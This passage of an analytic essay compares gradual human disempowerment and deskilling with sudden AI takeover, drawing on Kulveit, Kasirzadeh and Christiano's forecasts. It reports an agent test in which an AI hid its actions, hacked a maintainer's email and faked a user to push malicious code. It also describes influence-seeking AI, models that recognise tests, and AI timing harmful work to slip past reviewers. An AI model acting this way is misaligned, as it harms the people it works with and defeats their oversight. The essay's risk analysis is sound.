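Leaders might also give up control knowingly. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that some leaders would accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting their AI act freely afterwards. Others would then have to make similar bargains to keep up. The impatient manager in Caosun and Aral's model makes the same kind of choice on a smaller scale.

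Roger and Davidson both think a few people gaining power is more likely than everyone losing it. Davidson guesses that if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Davidson also tried to make the best case for the opposing view. In that scenario, companies stop selling truthful AI because customers prefer flattery, and people adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. Davidson found this more convincing than expected, but still not very likely.

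Douglas agreed with much of Roger's criticism but replied that he could still picture serious disempowerment even if none of Roger's assumptions failed completely. He expected the assumption about AI rights to weaken first. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, goes further. His *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats the scenario as the default outcome even if every AI does what its user and developer want.

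*Extreme power concentration* also argues that solving alignment would leave great power with whoever controls the AI. For most citizens this may differ little from AI itself taking control, since they would lose their influence either way. But the remedy is different, because laws can bind a few powerful people if others still have the means to enforce them. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, told Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that centuries of thinking about checks and balances could help. Among other things, she suggested giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems.

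### Does the skill move elsewhere?

Past automation destroyed some skills and created demand for others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, displaced workers often suffered badly, but many workers' wages later rose strongly. Losing a skill does not necessarily make a person less free. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go wherever they want using GPS.

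This reassurance depends on AI leaving people with other valuable work. According to the report, some economists expect much lower wages and employment if AI becomes better than people at nearly all tasks, and nobody knows whether it will create enough new jobs that need people. The effect on workers also depends on which tasks software takes over. If it takes over the expert part of a job, more people can do the job but it pays less. If it takes over the simpler part, the job pays better but employs fewer people, and the recent fall in junior hiring looks more like this case.

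Even if workers move to new tasks, they still need some of their old knowledge. An accountant who supervises ten AI agents no longer needs to calculate depreciation quickly, but must still recognise a balance sheet that cannot be right. A country could therefore have full employment and plenty of new skills but still lack people who can check the systems it depends on.

### From one firm to a whole society

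*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) extends the argument about loss of skill from software companies to entire institutions, and warns that they may use up their future capacity for present convenience. Extending the argument is reasonable for skill, because firms that use similar software and train fewer beginners all draw on the same shrinking group of experts. But nobody has yet measured a shortage of experts caused by AI.

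The step from many small delegations to a loss of human control is much more speculative. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society that slides towards disaster almost unopposed, whereas people usually organise against changes that threaten them. People also react to what they expect AI to do, so strikes, bans or political conflict could change how AI develops long before it made anyone powerless. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people can choose whether to go through.

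Several of the organisations described earlier corrected themselves. Ford brought in experienced engineers, the accounting firm relearned its work after complaints, and the department behind Robodebt changed course after a test case reached court. Each time, somebody saw the harm and had enough power to make the organisation respond.

Kulveit and colleagues' scenario requires customers, courts and voters to lose their power to hold organisations to account, or to be persuaded not to use it. This political change could happen even if loan officers could still read a balance sheet well, so regular practice and planted errors would do little to prevent it. No study of automation bias or deskilling has observed such a change, because these studies examine only people inside organisations. Researchers could look for it, for example, by testing whether government agencies that automate more of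 their decisions become slower to correct them after complaints, court rulings and lost elections.

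## How gradual and sudden risks are weighed against each other

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without any single disaster. Other writers mainly fear a sudden disaster, usually an AI takeover. Governments and research funders have limited money and attention, so even people who take both dangers seriously disagree about which to deal with first.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

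An existential risk is one that could end in human extinction or in a decline from which humanity never recovers. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI might cause this. A decisive risk is the possibility of one abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI, far more capable than any person, whose goal is to make paperclips. It takes over factories and power supplies to make more of them, and gets rid of people because they might switch it off. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes a permanent collapse.

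Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. AI has filled the news with convincing fakes, governments watch their citizens constantly, criminals break into household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society can withstand each of these problems on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Unstable financial markets collapse, people who no longer know what to believe start rioting, and regional conflicts grow into wars while governments struggle at home.

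The 2040 story ends almost as abruptly as the paperclip story, but for a different reason. In the paperclip story, one unchecked AI reaches every part of the economy. In the 2040 story, many separate systems each damage one part of society, and without that damage the same blackout would have done much less harm.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. But connections also help countries recover, for instance by sharing vaccines, and the pandemic did not cause a collapse. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative path less plausible than the decisive one. That is fair, though partly because nobody has a reliable probability for either. The 2040 scenario leaves out deskilling, which would fit easily, since the blackout would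 last longer if engineers had forgotten how to restart a power grid by hand.

### Christiano's two stories of failure

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's ratings of its answers. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he wrote that things would probably not go wrong through a malicious AI surprising its creators, and described two alternatives.

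In the first scenario, humanity goes out "with a whimper". AI becomes extremely good at reaching goals that are easy to measure. A police force that wants fewer reported crimes can prevent crime or discourage people from reporting it, and trial and error will find whichever works better. For a while people notice such problems and correct the measures. Eventually society becomes too complicated for them to do this without AI, which pursues easily measured goals of its own. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really are getting richer.

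The second story ends "with a bang". Training favours AI systems that score well, and a system that seeks influence for its own sake may score very well, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. Such systems behave as intended until people depend on them too much to recover if many fail together. Christiano expected this collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, and the disruption would expose others to conditions absent from their training, so they would fail too.

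The gradual risk creates the dependence that makes the sudden one possible, and the gradual phase may be short. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a state of partial loss would be unstable. If AI were fairly well aligned, people would use it to undo the damage, and if they had lost the power to undo it, they would go on to lose nearly everything. Christiano agreed that the gradual phase could look brief to an onlooker, and thought a takeover might follow within a year or so. On this view, the two risks are largely stages of one process. But this applies only to a society with extremely powerful AI, whereas an accounting firm can lose its skills by relying on ordinary software.

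### The warning of November 2026

Christiano gave a much more urgent forecast when he opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems with their own goals would run the world, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible, and hoped governments would slow it down.

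In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published days later, Patel (2026) asked about the risk in the coming year alone. Christiano said it was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them significantly. He also said that, without a slowdown, the chance of superintelligence within a year was about one in three.

In 2019 Christiano wrote that if AI progressed fast enough, he would expect something closer to the familiar image of a surprise takeover. He now thinks very fast progress is likely, so his current view is less of a reversal than it seems.

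Christiano has led alignment work at OpenAI and headed the US government's AI Safety Institute. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, while saying that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. His expertise is a reason to take the forecast seriously, but the percentages are personal judgements. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite an older survey of machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. That estimate was not limited to a three-year period.

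Christiano's evidence includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, described in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). To complete a challenge, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When the software's maintainers stood in its way, it hid what it had done, hacked a maintainer's email and created a fake user to argue that the change was reasonable. This is good evidence that an AI agent may deceive people to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that such an agent could keep power against governments trying to stop it.

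### Comparing the two risks

| | Gradual loss of skill and control | Sudden AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Some skill loss seems likely, but nobody has a sound estimate for permanent loss of control | Christiano: closer to 10% than 1% within a year, about 50% within three at full speed |
| Severity | Usually limited for one firm, possibly extreme for a whole society | Loss of human control, and possibly many or all lives |
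| Warning signs | Measurable, but easy to miss while the software works | Deception and rule-breaking in tests, perhaps no warning of the event itself |
| Reversibility | Good at first, worse as experts and alternatives disappear | Probably none |
| Quality of evidence | Experiments and field studies on individuals, one detailed case of a firm, little on society | Incidents, tests of AI systems, theory and expert judgement |
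| Who can act | Almost any employer, professional body or regulator | Mainly AI companies and governments |

The probabilities in the table measure different things. A hospital can be nearly certain that some of its doctors will lose some skill, but this implies very little about the chance that humanity loses control. It would be fairer to compare a takeover with an equally permanent gradual loss of control, and neither has happened.

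Kasirzadeh recommends central control for decisive (sudden) risks, including international monitoring of advanced AI development and coordinated emergency plans, much as governments try to limit nuclear weapons. For accumulative (gradual) risks, Kasirzadeh recommends many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do, and would combine the two approaches. A bank can act on gradual risks itself, for example by testing its loan officers, but it has little influence over how an AI company trains its next model.

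### The case for putting sudden risk first

A bank that lets its officers' skills decline too far can retrain them and warn other banks, but people cannot learn from an AI takeover and do better next time. In 2023, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, appeals to the principle that a larger possible harm deserves attention at a lower probability.

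Timing strengthens the argument. If Christiano is right about the next year, putting off precautions that would have worked leaves roughly a one in ten chance of permanent loss of control. Putting off practice for loan officers by a year would do much less harm. At the rate of skill loss that Caosun and Aral assume, the officers would suffer about a quarter of their eventual loss in that time, and could regain the skill.

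The precautions also have to be in place before something goes wrong. Christiano argues in Patel's interview that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their systems and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, even if a company slowed down after seeing its AI go wrong, anyone who had stolen the AI would still have it.

Much of this depends on how likely the harm is and whether the proposed precautions work. If the true risk over the next year were one in 10,000, the expected harm from delay would be a thousand times smaller, and a costly pause would be harder to justify. Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

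### The case for putting gradual risk first

Gradual risk can already be measured, though the results so far conflict. An employer can find out within months whether a remedy works, but nobody can test a defence against a real takeover as directly. Money spent on keeping people in practice may therefore be less likely to be wasted, although it may prevent less harm.

Gradual harm also has no obvious moment that makes people respond. A takeover attempt would alarm every government that noticed it, but the Finnish accounting firm lost its knowledge over seven years while its tax reports remained excellent.

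Loss of skill can also weaken the response to other risks, including sudden ones. Christiano told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. The people who must judge whether a reassuring test result can be trusted will do it badly if they have stopped practising.

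Gradual change can also become irreversible. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people handing work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. They could not later take that work back, because they would have no alternative to the AI workforce, which would be much more powerful than they were and would not want the change. They might get no warning before their last chance to reverse the handover had passed.

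The weakness of this case is that it extrapolates a long way, from a measured fall in adenoma detection to the end of human control. Also, if superintelligence arrives within three years, a profession's shortage of well-trained beginners in 2040 may not matter much.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University compare AI to electricity and the internet. They object to treating it as a separate species or a potentially superintelligent being, as most takeover scenarios do. They think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

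*AI as Normal Technology* proposes making reduced uncertainty a main aim of policy and preparing for catastrophes mostly through resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover. According to the critic oliviahelens in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, it also argues that drastic measures against superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. The critic thinks the paper is probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but considers this the wrong question. The critic thinks it matters more whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

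On this view, keeping people able to work without their software is a central safety measure, because it lets a hospital or power company survive a failure. This resilience is also useful against the kind of takeover Christiano describes, but it would not be enough. Skilled engineers can help a society recover from a blackout, while recovery from a takeover would also require defeating the systems that had taken over.

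The Claude agent that worked around the software's maintainers counts against the view that AI will remain an ordinary tool. It does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because companies could respond by giving agents less access, as they would restrict any unsafe product. In their guide, they also warn readers against adopting the thesis merely because one new model disappoints, and by the same logic one impressive model does not disprove it. They find it hard to see a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. If they are right, a government cannot simply adopt a compromise between the two and has to look for measures that help in both cases.

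### A worked example

Gan and Gan's simulation can be used to weigh a steady benefit against a rare, concentrated loss. The organisation with the strongest automated checker caught the most errors while the checker worked, but its staff kept almost no skill for when the checker failed. If 10,000 errors arrive at a steady rate and the checker is down 2% of the time, about 200 of them arrive while it is down.

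| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Missed while the checker works (of 9,800) | 1,294 (13.2%) | 69 (0.7%) |
| Missed while it is down (of 200) | 50 (25.0%) | 157 (78.5%) |
| Total missed | 1,344 | 226 |

The stronger checker prevents 1,225 ordinary misses and causes 107 extra misses during interruptions. It is therefore the better choice unless a miss during an interruption does more than about 11.4 times as much harm as an ordinary one (1,225 ÷ 107).

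These figures overstate the loss because they describe the moment the checker fails, before people start to rebuild their skill. With the average miss rates for whole interruptions (41.3% with the stronger checker and 23.0% with the weaker one), the break-even point rises to about 33 times. The simulated organisations also expected their checkers to be down a fifth of the time. An organisation that expected 2% downtime would probably keep a different amount of skill, so the example shows how to make the comparison and is not a forecast.

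For the bank, a bad loan costs about the same on any day, so the stronger checker is clearly the better choice. A power company might choose differently, because an error that its staff miss during an emergency can cause further failures. If a missed error could lead to a permanent loss of control, no fixed multiple would be high enough, and the choice would depend almost entirely on how likely that loss was.

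The calculation also assumes that errors are no more common during interruptions than at other times. An attacker would wait for an interruption, and so might an AI system trying to get harmful work past its reviewers. At the table's miss rates, the stronger checker would lose its advantage once about 19% of errors arrived during interruptions, even if every miss did equal harm. Gan and Gan point out that a minimum standard for unaided detection protects against this timing, and that it can be set without estimating how often interruptions happen. The standard does not protect against an attacker who chooses a kind of error that reviewers never practised on.

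### How each risk changes the other

In the example, the same interruption causes 50 misses in one organisation and 157 in the other, mainly because their staff differ in skill. Gradual loss of skill can therefore turn a manageable shock into a serious one. Christiano made a similar point about society in 2019. He found it hard to see how people without AI could withstand a chain of automation failures unless they had already made a large and perhaps very expensive effort to depend less on fragile machines.

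A shock can also prompt an organisation to rebuild lost skills, as it did for the Finnish accountants, but only if the organisation survives and still has someone who can teach those skills. Christiano noted that a society that becomes good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one, and would then go straight from minor incidents to a failure too large to recover from.

Measures against one risk can reduce or increase the other. Slowing AI development, as Christiano wants, would give employers more time to find out which skills their staff are losing. But if an AI company relies on more AI to monitor its systems for signs of a takeover, its researchers may get less practice at spotting those signs.

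### Does attention to one crowd out the other?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in 2024 in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated several possible effects of AI.

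The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In every group in the third experiment, people thought these harms were more likely than existential ones.

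One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could be due to chance. Its margin of error includes a fall of at most about 0.2 points, so the earlier result was probably due to chance or overstated the effect.

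These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms. They did not test the effect of years of coverage, and they took place more than two years before Christiano's warning. Hoes and Gilardi also did not ask about deskilling. Deskilling is less familiar than bias or extinction, so attention to either of those could reduce concern about it without affecting the answers they measured.

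Institutions may behave differently from individuals, since a regulator with ten inspectors has to choose what they inspect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's experimental findings with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. It concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but do not establish what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

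*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds several of them doubtful. For example, critics say that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and that faster development then made more people worry about existential risk. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible if people discuss only abstract future systems and play down current harms, or if technology executives use their prominence to argue for self-regulation.

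Many of the remedies are funded from separate budgets. A bank that pays for its officers to practise takes nothing from an AI company's security budget. Remedies are more likely to compete where regulators, research funders and legislators have to divide one budget or timetable between both kinds of risk. Researchers could test for this competition by comparing how these bodies allocated staff and grants before and after a prominent warning such as Christiano's.
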